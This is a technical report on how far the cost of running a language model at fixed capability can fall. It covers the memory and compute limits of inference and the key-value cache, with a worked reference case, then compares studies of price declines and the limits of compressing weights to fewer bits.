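# How much further the cost of running an AI model of fixed capability can fall

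## What determines the cost of running a model

Inference is the use of a trained AI model to produce output. For a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, it means processing and writing text on specialised chips, and most of its cost is time on those chips. The question here is how much further that cost can fall at fixed capability, meaning a stated level of performance on stated tasks, held constant when comparing costs. The answer matters for more than prices, because with a fixed stock of chips, a tenfold cut in the cost of inference lets ten times as many copies of a model work at once.

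### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

Language models handle text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, set during training. To choose the next token, a chip works through these numbers layer by layer, multiplying and adding.

The machine handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel, because all of it is already available. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Attention, the mechanism that relates a new token to all the earlier ones, uses a set of vectors (keys and values) for every earlier token. The machine keeps these vectors in memory, in the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step.

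The key-value cache grows in proportion to the context, which is the input plus the model's output so far. In an ordinary design, each token takes up 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates 327,680 bytes per token for Meta's Llama 3 70B (2024). At that rate, one request with 128,000 tokens of context takes up 42 GB.

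Prefill and decode are limited by different parts of the chip. During prefill, the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of input tokens, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic and is compute-bound. During decode, it uses each fetched weight for only one token per request, so the arithmetic units mostly wait for data and the work is memory-bound. The Chinese developer DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separately sized groups of chips for this reason, according to its own paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). In DeepSeek's production statistics for one day in February 2025, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a node of eight H800 chips processed about 73,700 input tokens a second during prefill or generated about 14,800 output tokens a second during decode. About 56 percent of the input tokens came from a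 stored cache and needed no computing, so the rate for fresh input was closer to 32,000 tokens a second, a little over twice the output rate.

### The cost of one token

Each active parameter, that is, each parameter that the model uses for the token in hand, takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A token therefore needs about 2 FLOP (floating-point operations) per active parameter. The chip must also fetch weights and caches from memory at every step. It can fetch and calculate at the same time, so a step lasts as long as the slower of the two activities. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, builds a full model of inference on this principle. Without the network, which comes in later, it reduces to:

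step time = max [ (W + B × L × k) / M , 2 × A × B / C ]

W stands for the size of the weights in bytes, B for the batch (the number of requests that the machine serves in the same step), L for the tokens of context per request and k for the bytes of cache per token. A is the number of active parameters. M and C describe the machine: bytes per second from memory, and FLOP per second. Each step yields one token for every request, so dividing by B and multiplying by the price P of a second on the machine gives the cost:

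cost per token = P × max [ W / (B × M) + L × k / M , 2 × A / C ]

The batch size B now divides only the weight term. The chips read the weights once for a batch of 100 requests, so each request accounts for a hundredth of that reading. Requests don't share a cache in this formula, because each has its own context, so the amount of cache to read grows in proportion to the batch size. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model with about 360 kB of cache per token. At 100,000 tokens of context, the chips read 36 GB of cache for every token they generate. On H100 chips at $2 an hour, that reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens at any batch size. Later designs with smaller caches have cut this figure several-fold.

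With short contexts, enlarging the batch adds almost no time to each step until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, Erdil calculates that the two times are equal at a batch size of p × C / (2 × M), where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C is the chip's arithmetic speed in operations per second, and M is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. With the H100's rated figures, this is about 300 requests.

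A mixture-of-experts model needs a much larger batch than a dense model. It consists largely of sub-networks ("experts"), and only a few of them work on any one token. A single request uses few of the weights, but different requests use different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that a large batch can force the machine to load nearly the whole model at each step, so the operator needs many more users to reach the same economy of scale. If routing is random, Erdil's formula gives the share of experts used by a batch of B requests as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^B, where s is the ratio of all experts to active ones. For a model that picks 8 experts out of 384, ten requests use 19 percent of them and 142 requests use 95 percent. Using only a few experts per token therefore saves arithmetic at every batch size but saves memory reads only when the batch is small.

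### The reference case

The savings are easier to compare on one example, so this report uses an invented model running on an invented machine. Both have rounded figures close to those of real products.

| Quantity | Reference case |
| --- | --- |
| Parameters | 1 trillion, of which 32 billion are active |
| Weights | 4 bits each, 500 GB in all |
| Key-value cache | 70 kB per token of context |
| Machine | 8 accelerators with 1,500 GB of memory, 64 TB/s and 36 PFLOP/s in all |
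| Price (assumed) | $24 an hour |

The model is based on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and expert weights in a 4-bit format. The real file is larger than 500 GB because some weights keep a higher precision. Simon Willison found it to be 594 GB, which would leave room for 9 percent fewer requests in the long-context example below. The cache figure comes from DeepSeek-V3, for which Zhao and colleagues give 70.272 kB per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed vector in place of full keys and values. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) puts its cache at 1,152 bytes per token per layer, which gives the same 70.272 kB over 61 layers. Kimi K2 Thinking also has 61 layers and uses latent attention.

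The reference machine is the DGX B200, a server with eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. NVIDIA (2026) lists 1,440 GB of memory, 64 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and two figures for 8-bit arithmetic, 72 and 36 PFLOP/s. The larger figure applies only if half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern, so 36 is the one to use. NVIDIA now sells a newer generation, Rubin, with 288 GB of memory and 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth per chip.

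### Two worked examples

If the operator fills the memory with 500 GB of weights and 1,000 GB of caches, the machine reads all of it once per step, which takes 1,500 GB ÷ 64 TB/s, or 23.4 milliseconds. Each user then receives about 43 tokens a second, regardless of context length, but fewer users fit when contexts are longer.

A request with 100,000 tokens of context, roughly what an agent has after working through a large code base, needs 7 GB of cache. About 142 such requests fit in memory at once, and the machine generates about 6,100 tokens a second. A short chat of 2,000 tokens needs only 140 MB, so about 7,140 fit.

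| | 100,000 tokens of context | 2,000 tokens of context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cache per request | 7 GB | 0.14 GB |
| Requests in the batch | about 142 | about 7,140 |
| Time to read memory | 23.4 ms | 23.4 ms |
| Time for arithmetic on the weights | 0.25 ms | 12.7 ms |
| Output, tokens per second | about 6,100 | about 305,000 |
| Cost per million output tokens | about $1.09 | about $0.02 |

The same model on the same machine costs fifty times as much per token in the long-context case as in the short-context case. In the long-context case, about $0.73 of the $1.09 goes to reading caches and the rest to reading weights. The arithmetic units do useful work for only about one percent of the step, so halving the arithmetic would save nothing. In the short-context case, arithmetic already fills more than half the step, so an operator who used smaller caches to double the number of requests would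 reach the compute limit.

Both examples leave out the arithmetic for attention. Erdil's formula gives about 8 million FLOP for each token in the cache, using Kimi K2 Thinking's 64 attention heads and a compressed vector of 512 numbers. A full memory holds about 14 million tokens in either example, so attention adds about 3 ms of arithmetic to each step. That fits within the 23.4 ms in the long-context case and brings the short-context total to about 16 ms. But Erdil, whose calculations for DeepSeek-V3 assume H100 chips and several drafted tokens per step, finds that attention arithmetic often becomes the limit for models with latent attention at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

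Real machines also run below their rated speeds. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 75 percent of its memory bandwidth and 70 percent of its arithmetic speed, and the bandwidth discount alone would raise $1.09 to about $1.46. DeepSeek's production statistics allow a rougher check. In Atlas Cloud's copy, the average context was 4,989 tokens, at which the reference machine would generate about 122,000 tokens a second by the formula. DeepSeek's nodes generated 14,800, about an eighth as many. Slower memory accounts for a factor of about 2.4, since eight chips of the generation DeepSeek used read about 26 TB/s in total. The remaining factor of three to four comes from DeepSeek's larger 8-bit weights and everything the formula omits, such as network traffic, uneven load on the experts and hours of low demand. The dollar figures are therefore lower bounds. The ratios between them are more reliable,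 and estimating the remaining savings requires only ratios.

### Speed and network delay

Users who want more than 43 tokens a second have to pay more, because fewer requests can share each step. A faster step leaves less time to read memory.

Part of each step also goes to delays that don't depend on the amount of data. The chips hold different pieces of the model and must exchange results several times per layer, and every exchange takes a minimum amount of time. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the research organisation's summary of Erdil's paper, calls network latency a critical bottleneck for fast inference. Without this latency, an operator could keep quadrupling the speed for each doubling of the cost per token by spreading the model over more chips. In practice, the speed of a dense model falls roughly with the square root of its parameter count and rises only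 with the cube root of memory bandwidth.

For the reference case, Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer, each with about 9 microseconds of network delay within one server and 4 more for starting a computation. Over 61 layers that adds up to about 3 ms per step, which is small compared with the step time of 23.4 ms. If the operator doubles the speed to 85 tokens a second for each request, at 100,000 tokens of context, a step can last only 11.7 ms. After the fixed delay, that leaves time to read about 560 GB, enough to serve 39 requests. Their caches take up about 273 GB, and the rest is the 56 percent of the experts that such a small batch uses. Total output drops to about 3,300 tokens a second, and the cost rises to about $2.00 per million tokens.

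Networks between servers are slower still. Zhao and colleagues calculate an upper limit on DeepSeek-V3's speed when each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Every token travels to nine experts and back as a vector of about 7,000 numbers. At 50 GB/s this takes 121 microseconds, and it happens twice per layer because two half-batches alternate, one computing while the other communicates. The 61 layers add up to 14.76 ms per token, or 67 tokens a second, not counting computing time. With the 900 GB/s links of a 72-chip Blackwell rack, the same calculation gives a theoretical 1,200 tokens a second, which Zhao and colleagues say is untested.

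Measurements on real hardware also show that generating tokens faster for each user raises the cost per token, though by varying amounts. The chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis reports on its benchmark page *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* that going from 40 to 70 tokens a second per user raises the cost per million tokens from $1.19 to $4.20 on the H100, and from $0.08 to $0.18 on the 72-chip GB300 rack. In another SemiAnalysis comparison, going from 54 to 77 tokens a second on a GB200 rack raises the cost only from $0.082 to $0.091. These figures spread the cost over input and output tokens together, so they are not directly comparable with the $1.09 above. But they show that a "cost per token" can be off by a factor of several if the speed and context length aren't stated.

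### Headroom, and the wrong baseline

Headroom is the factor by which cost at fixed capability can still fall from 2026 practice on the same chips. Faster chips also lower the cost per token, but they add to the stock of hardware, so a forecast that already includes chip production would count them twice if headroom included them. This distinction matters when reading vendors' claims. NVIDIA advertises that its Rubin racks cut the cost per token to a tenth of the previous generation's, based on Kimi K2 Thinking in "highly interactive" use. Under the formula above, eight Rubin chips would generate 2.8 times as many tokens as the reference machine at 100,000 tokens of context.

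The most common error in estimates of headroom is to start from a model that nobody would run at scale any more, and so count savings that operators have already made as future ones. An example is a dense model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each and the same cache size per token as Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024 whose cache takes 516 kB per token according to Zhao and colleagues. The weights take up 2,000 GB, so the model needs two reference machines, which together cost $48 an hour. With 100,000 tokens of context, 19 requests fit into the remaining memory, the two machines generate about 820 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost about $16. With 2,000 tokens of context, arithmetic is the limit, because each token takes 2 trillion FLOP at half the 8-bit rate, and a million tokens cost about $0.74.

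These are factors of 15 and 34 against the reference case. A forecast that starts from the dense model would count past savings from 4-bit weights, sparsity and a compressed cache as future ones. Kimi K2 Thinking already ships with 4-bit expert weights. Sparsity is also ordinary practice, and the Korean model A.X K2 uses 33 billion of its 688 billion parameters for each token, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The dense model's extra cost also brings little extra capability. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to Kimi K2, compares a dense model of 32 billion parameters with a sparse one of 36 billion that activates 4 billion, both trained on the same data. The sparse model equals the dense one or stays within a few points of it on every benchmark. This is only one pair of small models, so it does not settle what a dense equivalent of a trillion-parameter model would look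 like.

Untuned software inflates a baseline in the same way. After DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026, AMD's engineers made it run more than a hundred times faster on AMD chips within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis. An estimate that used launch day as its baseline would have shown a hundredfold saving within the month, but an operator whose software was already tuned would have gained almost none of it.

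The reference case is a little behind the best practice of 2026 in some respects. It generates one token per step, whereas DeepSeek-V3 already drafted extra tokens and checked them in parallel. Its cache follows a design that DeepSeek has since replaced in V4, which combines a short sliding window with compressed caches (LMSYS, 2026). When a saving is calculated from the reference case, only the part that such systems have not already achieved counts as headroom.

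## Measuring how fast the cost has fallen

Developers rarely publish what it costs them to run a model, so estimates of the past decline start from prices. An analyst picks a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a score on it, finds the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, and fits a trend to the prices. The analyst must then remove the part of the decline that came from faster chips or thinner profit margins, because neither counts as headroom. Published estimates of the decline range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year, mostly because the studies carry out these steps differently.

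### The level and the unit of price

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on it in January 2025 for an average of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. By their estimate, the cost fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year.

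That is a price per question, but price lists quote a price per token. The two can move in opposite directions because a reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. If a new model costs a third as much per token as the old one but writes six times as many tokens, each answer costs twice as much. List prices also do not fall at the top of the range. The forum essay *Commodifying thinking* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable, a 2026 model, at $50 per million output tokens, ten times the price of the weaker Haiku 4.5.

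Epoch AI's first series tracked price per token from April 2023 to March 2025, according to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. It showed prices falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Because the series used price per token, it missed any growth in the number of tokens per answer, which mattered more once reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

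*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measures the expected cost of one correct solution. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds one time in five has a cost-of-pass of 5 cents. By this measure, the price fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, and by a factor of 3.2 a year on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics exam. Cost-of-pass leaves out the cost of checking each attempt, so it is a fair price only where the buyer can recognise a correct answer at little expense.

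### Following the cheapest model

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, made the most careful attempt to price whole benchmark runs. They took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the lowest price per token any provider charged at the time. The prices came from archived copies of the comparison site Artificial Analysis and cover April 2024 to November 2025. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, because a model whose price changed is counted more than once. They did the same for a mock version of AIME and for SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software.

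They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log (price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit (score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score Y is ln (Y / (1 − Y)). It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, so that going from 90 to 95 percent counts as much as going from 50 to 68. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the price at a fixed score. Exponentiating it gives the factor by which the price changes each year.

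The main fit uses only models on the price-performance frontier. Gundlach and colleagues drop every model that an earlier one beats on both score and price, which leaves 53 GPQA prices and 42 AIME prices.

| Fall in price per year (90% interval) | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier models | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Frontier, open-weight models only | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) |
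| The same, after removing hardware gains | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |
| All open-weight models, after removing hardware gains | 0.85× (0.4 to 1.7) | 1.9× (1.0 to 3.6) |

The headline figure of 5 to 10 times a year comes from the first row. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7 times a year, but it is based on 13 prices and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, which is compatible with no fall.

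In the last row, which leaves out the frontier filter, the decline among open models shrinks to little or nothing (a figure below 1 means that prices rose). Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers also optimise for speed and for abilities that the benchmark doesn't test, so most models are poor value on any single test. That is plausible, and buyers care about the best offer, not the average one. But the filter keeps a later model with the same score as an earlier one only if it is cheaper, so the fit is very unlikely to show a rising price. Some models will also have set records because of a lucky benchmark run or a promotional price.

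The price also falls faster when the capability level is new. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA score, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. Roodman and Bye find the same pattern over time on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The price of a newly reached score falls 66 percent per quarter, or by a factor of 75 a year, but two years later it falls 32 percent per quarter, or by a factor of 4.7 a year. Their average is a factor of 13 a year. They suggest that a developer can charge a premium while no one else has reached the same level, and that competition and better technology then quickly remove that premium. The drop from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna, by a factor of 80 a year, is a poor guide to the average because it belongs to this early phase.

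Although the cost of running a model of fixed capability has fallen, Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running whichever model holds the record on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, based on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark. When they hold the cost of the run constant, roughly half of the apparent progress among frontier models on GPQA Diamond disappears. A user who always buys the newest model can therefore see their bills rise.

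### Removing margins and hardware

A closed model's price includes whatever margin its developer can get. Anyone can download and serve an open-weight model, so its hosts compete and can't charge far above their costs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the trend for open models as the better measure of technical change, and the gap between closed and open models as a rough measure of competition. In the table, the yearly factor for all frontier models is 1.2 times that for open ones on GPQA and 2.5 times on AIME.

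Next they divide by the gain in hardware, assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.43. On GPQA, this splits the total decline into factors of about 1.2 for competition, 1.4 for hardware and 3.2 for everything else. On AIME, the factors are about 2.5, 1.4 and 3.3. They call the last factor algorithmic progress and put it at "around 3×" a year. It includes better serving software and sparser models, but also better training data and the transfer of ability into smaller models.

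There are two reasons to think that 3 is too high. The first is that the hardware adjustment uses price-performance in arithmetic, while decode in the reference case spends most of its time reading memory. Epoch AI has since built an index of chips' inference performance that also counts memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. Both figures describe total capacity in a later year, not performance per dollar. But if inference performance per dollar had outgrown arithmetic per dollar by the same factor of 1.8 in 2024 and 2025, the remainder of 3.2 would shrink to 1.8.

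Gundlach and colleagues also compare their figure with work on energy efficiency by Saad-Falcon and colleagues as an outside check. That work found a gain of 3.1 times from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant, or roughly 1.8 times a year over about two years. Energy use is different from price, and the tasks differ, but the check still supports a number nearer 2 than 3.

### Why the estimates disagree

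Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a far slower decline using a hedonic index, a method that statistical agencies use for computers. The index regresses prices on a measure of quality and on the month, and takes the month effects as the change in price at constant quality. Zhu estimated each model's quality from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks and matched these estimates to 21,024 list prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell about 40 percent a year, or by a factor of 1.7. Other ways of treating errors in the quality scale give factors between 1.4 and 2.4.

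*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into price tiers. Prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier (1.6-fold). Du finds no usable trend for flagship models because new reasoning models kept entering at high prices.

| Study | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, first series | cheapest price per token at a given score | 2023 to 2025 | 9 to 900× |
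| Roodman and Bye | cheapest price per question at a given score | since 2023 | 13× |
| Erol and colleagues | cost of one correct solution | up to 2025 | 3.2× and 24.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | frontier price of a benchmark run | 2024 to 2025 | 5 to 12× |
| Zhu | average price per token at a given quality | 2025 to 2026 | 1.7× |
| Du | price per token within a tier | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6 to 1.9× |

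Du's half-lives describe the cost of staying in a market segment, so they are of little use for measuring the cost of fixed capability. The tiers depend on price and market position, so a model that becomes cheap enough counts as an economy model, and the models inside each tier improve from year to year.

Zhu's index holds capability constant, but it averages over every model on sale, including many that are poor value. One very cheap release can greatly reduce the lowest price for a given capability while barely moving an average over hundreds of listings. This is how the index could stay flat from January to July 2026 even though GPT-5.6 Luna sharply cut the price of a 75 percent score. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, the price at constant quality fell by a factor of 7 a year when Zhu counted each model equally, and by a factor of about 21 when Zhu weighted them by the tokens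 customers used, because customers had moved to better-value models. But Zhu also followed the cheapest models above a fixed quality, and their price per token fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year. Averaging therefore can't explain the whole gap, and the choice of period and of quality scale must account for some of it.

Prices move in jumps, so estimates from any short window are unreliable. Half of the decline in Zhu's main index came in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini arrived in February, and GPT-5 mini and nano arrived in September. Models already on sale hardly changed price in either month. Starting the window one month later excludes the February drop and lowers the yearly factor of decline from 1.7 to 1.5.

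The estimated rate also depends on how the data are fitted. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, fits the same data from the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot in three ways. The cost halves every 2.43 months if all the scatter is in the costs, but every 1.03 months if it is all in the dates. Over a year, the first rate reduces the cost by a factor of about 31 and the second by a factor of about 3,200. Many of the very high yearly rates come from compounding a few months of data in this way.

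Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but had too little data to establish whether it was rising or falling. The index rises by about 36 percent a year from April 2025 and by more than 100 percent a year from September 2025, but falls by about 38 percent a year from March 2026. All the intervals include zero. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported a per-task result, but the revised version withdraws it. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), so they can't refute its estimate of a 13-fold fall per year.

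The best-supported estimate is that the lowest cost of completing a task at a fixed score falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, including the effects of changes in hardware and profit margins. Roodman and Bye extend their rate back to 2021, but *The price of AI is crashing*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that Epoch AI tracked prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the trend before then.

### Where prices mislead

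A benchmark score can rise without any improvement in the capability it is supposed to measure. Training a small, cheap model on questions close to those in the test sharply lowers the price of a given score without lowering the price of real work. Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten benchmarks that link models on the quality scale. The test could be applied to nine of them, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if later models had seen the questions. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one standard correction for measurement error it cut the estimated fall in price from 2.1 times a year to 1.4. Tuning can distort a price trend without changing the ranking if it exaggerates the distance between models on the quality scale.

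Changes in profit margins cause a different error, because they move prices even when costs stay the same. If a developer charges four times its cost and a competitor forces it down to one and a third times, the price falls threefold with no change in cost. Du sees this happening in early 2025, when DeepSeek offered R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that the premium for reasoning reflected market power, since no firm could profitably sell at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. Du assumes that DeepSeek made a profit at that price and that the two models cost about the same to run. But DeepSeek's sparse design and compressed cache did lower its costs, so the 27-fold gap must reflect differences in both margin and cost, in proportions that nobody outside the companies knows.

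Prices can also be below cost when investors subsidize growth. The measured price decline then overstates the fall in cost while the subsidy grows and understates it when the subsidy ends. Gundlach and colleagues removed offers priced at zero, but a provider that charges half its cost stays in the data, and their method uses the lowest price at each date, which favors subsidized offers. Restricting the data to open-weight models reduces the distortion from profit margins but doesn't remove the one from subsidies. It also leaves only 35 frontier prices on GPQA, 30 on AIME, and too few on SWE-bench for an estimate.

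A list price is also an average over very different requests. Providers usually charge the same rate per token over a wide range of context lengths, although tokens with a long context cost far more to produce. If customers move from short chats to long agent tasks, the cost of serving them rises even if the list price stays the same. On the other hand, discounts for batch jobs and stored prompts let customers pay less than the list price.

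### From a speed to a distance

If the cost is falling by a factor of 3 each year, five more years at that rate would cut it by a factor of 243. The price data measure how fast the cost has fallen, but they don't show whether a further fall that large is possible.

Even when a price decline is slowing, the trend doesn't determine where it will stop. In Roodman and Bye's data, the price of a score falls 66 percent per quarter when the score is new and 32 percent per quarter two years later. If the logarithmic rate of decline keeps dropping by the same amount each quarter after that, it reaches zero in about 13 months, and the price falls only another 2.4-fold. If the logarithmic rate keeps shrinking by the same proportion instead, the price eventually falls about another 20-fold. If the decline stays at 32 percent per quarter, it has no limit. All three projections fit the same two measurements,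 and all three include the effects of faster chips and thinner margins.

The individual savings are a firmer basis for estimating how much further the cost can fall, because some of them have a foreseeable limit. For example, part of the past decline came from storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which made the weights four times smaller. A second fourfold cut would leave 1 bit per weight, and a third would leave a quarter of a bit.

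## Compressing the weights of a finished model

Post-training quantization stores the weights of a finished model in fewer bits without retraining the model. It requires only the weight file, usually a small sample of text, and a few minutes to a few days of computing. The reference case already uses 4 bits per weight, so any further savings from this method must come from using fewer than 4.

### Rounding to a grid

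Trained weights are usually 16-bit numbers. To store them in 4 bits, the engineer picks about 16 evenly spaced values, moves each weight to the nearest one and stores only its index. A scale factor s sets the spacing. Putzky, Genzel and colleagues (2026), in *Float8@2bits*, describe the usual rule, which divides the largest weight of a group by the largest integer of the format:

s = max |W| / Q

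stored integer = round (W / s)

restored weight = s × stored integer

If the integers run from −7 to 7 and the largest weight is 0.35, then the scale s is 0.05. A weight of 0.12 becomes the integer 2, which decodes to 0.10. But if the group contains one outlier of 3.5, s rises to 0.5 and every weight below 0.25 in magnitude becomes zero.

Giving each small group of weights its own scale factor limits this damage but takes extra bits. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format adds an 8-bit scale to every 16 weights, so its nominal 4 bits per weight are really 4.5. A few outlier weights also matter disproportionately. Putzky and colleagues cite earlier work that found fewer than ten "super weights" in a typical model, mostly in early layers, whose removal noticeably damages the whole model.

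Rounding each weight separately misses the chance to make errors cancel. Suppose two inputs to a layer are always equal, both have a weight of 0.4, and weights must be rounded to whole numbers. Both weights round to 0, so the layer outputs 0 instead of 0.8 times the shared input value. If the engineer instead rounds the first weight to 0 and adds the lost 0.4 to the second, the second becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1. The output is then off by only 0.2 times the input value.

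GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues published in 2023, does this for whole matrices. The engineer runs sample text through the model and records how the inputs of each layer vary together. The algorithm then rounds one column of the weight matrix (all the weights that multiply one input) and adjusts the columns it hasn't rounded yet to cancel as much of the error in the layer's output as it can. It repeats this for each column in turn, but can't correct the error from rounding the last one because there are no columns left to adjust.

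### The limit for Gaussian weights

Each extra bit halves the spacing of the grid of values a weight can take. If the rounding error is spread evenly over a spacing of ε, its mean square is ε²/12, so halving the spacing cuts the mean squared error to a quarter. With R bits per weight, the mean squared error is proportional to 2^(−2R).

Some weights can be given more bits than others. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) starts from a layer whose inputs are uncorrelated but differ in variance. If two inputs have variances of 16 and 1, an error in the first input's weight adds 16 times as much to the output error as an equal error in the second's. With 4 bits for each weight, the output error is proportional to the arithmetic mean of the variances, 8.5. With 5 bits for the first and 3 for the second, both weights contribute equally and the output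 error is proportional to the geometric mean, 4. An even split would need another 0.54 bit per weight to match that. Information theorists call the uneven allocation waterfilling, because inputs whose variance is below a "water level" get no bits.

For real layers, whose inputs are correlated, the smallest possible squared error in the output is, at high rates,

D = σ² × |Σ|^(1/n) × 2^(−2R)

Here σ² is the variance of the weights, n is the number of inputs, and Σ is the inputs' covariance matrix. The nth root of the determinant of Σ replaces the geometric mean. No method can do better on independent Gaussian weights, however long it runs.

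To reach this limit directly, the chip would need the principal directions of the inputs, which take a matrix about as large as the weights to store. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) gets close to the limit without that matrix. Its algorithm works through the columns as GPTQ does, but gives each column its own spacing, which is finer where the input varies more in ways the preceding inputs don't predict.

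A finer grid produces more distinct integers, so WaterSIC needs codes of varying length. It uses entropy coding, which gives shorter codes to more frequent values. If four values occur with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, codes of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits average 1.75 bits, while a fixed-width format needs 2. The average can't go below the entropy, −Σ p × log₂ p, which is also 1.75 bits here.

At high rates, WaterSIC needs at most 0.255 bit per weight more than the limit. This difference, ½ × log₂(2πe/12), comes from rounding numbers one at a time instead of in large blocks. At 4 bits per weight, a perfect method would therefore save 6.4 percent of the weight file. In the reference case that is 32 GB, enough for about 3 percent more requests with long contexts.

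Lifar and colleagues prove that GPTQ, even with entropy coding, can fall arbitrarily far short of the limit on unfavourable inputs, but it does well on real ones. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy calculate from Llama-3-8B's input statistics that GPTQ comes within about 0.1 bit of WaterSIC if a random rotation first mixes the inputs. Better rounding can therefore save very little at 4 bits. Going much lower means accepting a larger error, and how much error a model tolerates has to be found by experiment.

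### Measured losses from 4 bits to 1

The usual measure is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the actual next tokens of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lifar and colleagues measured the perplexity of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their fine-tuning adjusts only one scale factor per row and column and leaves the stored integers unchanged.

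| Bits per weight | WaterSIC | WaterSIC with fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 (original) | 9.76 | |
| 4 | 9.92 | 9.91 |
| 3 | 10.57 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 16.19 | 13.59 |
| 1 | 82.44 | 30.47 |

The loss is 1.5 percent at 4 bits, 7 percent at 3 and 39 percent at 2. Alibaba's larger Qwen3-8B loses less. At 2.125 bits, its perplexity rises from 9.73 to 10.18 with fine-tuning, an increase of under 5 percent, and to 11.37 without it. At the same size, ordinary GPTQ gives 57.5 and plain rounding gives 20 billion, so the choice of method matters a great deal at 2 bits, though it hardly matters at 4.

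Newer models seem harder to compress than older ones of the same size. Putzky and colleagues compressed several of Meta's models to 2.1 bits with their own method, which uses no sample text. The perplexity of Llama 2 70B (2023) rose by 17 percent, and that of Llama 3.1 70B (2024) by 70 percent. Meta trained the newer model on several times as much text, which probably means it uses more of the precision of its weights. If so, the heavily trained models of 2026, even those with a trillion parameters, will lose more at 2 bits than their size suggests. Lifar and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models, and Putzky and colleagues leave large mixture-of-experts models to later work.

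### Decoding speed

The operator compresses a model once and can take days to do it, but the chips must restore the weights at every step. Fixed-width codes are easy to unpack in parallel. With entropy coding, a chip can't find where one code starts until it has decoded the one before, so engineers have to cut the data into many independent streams.

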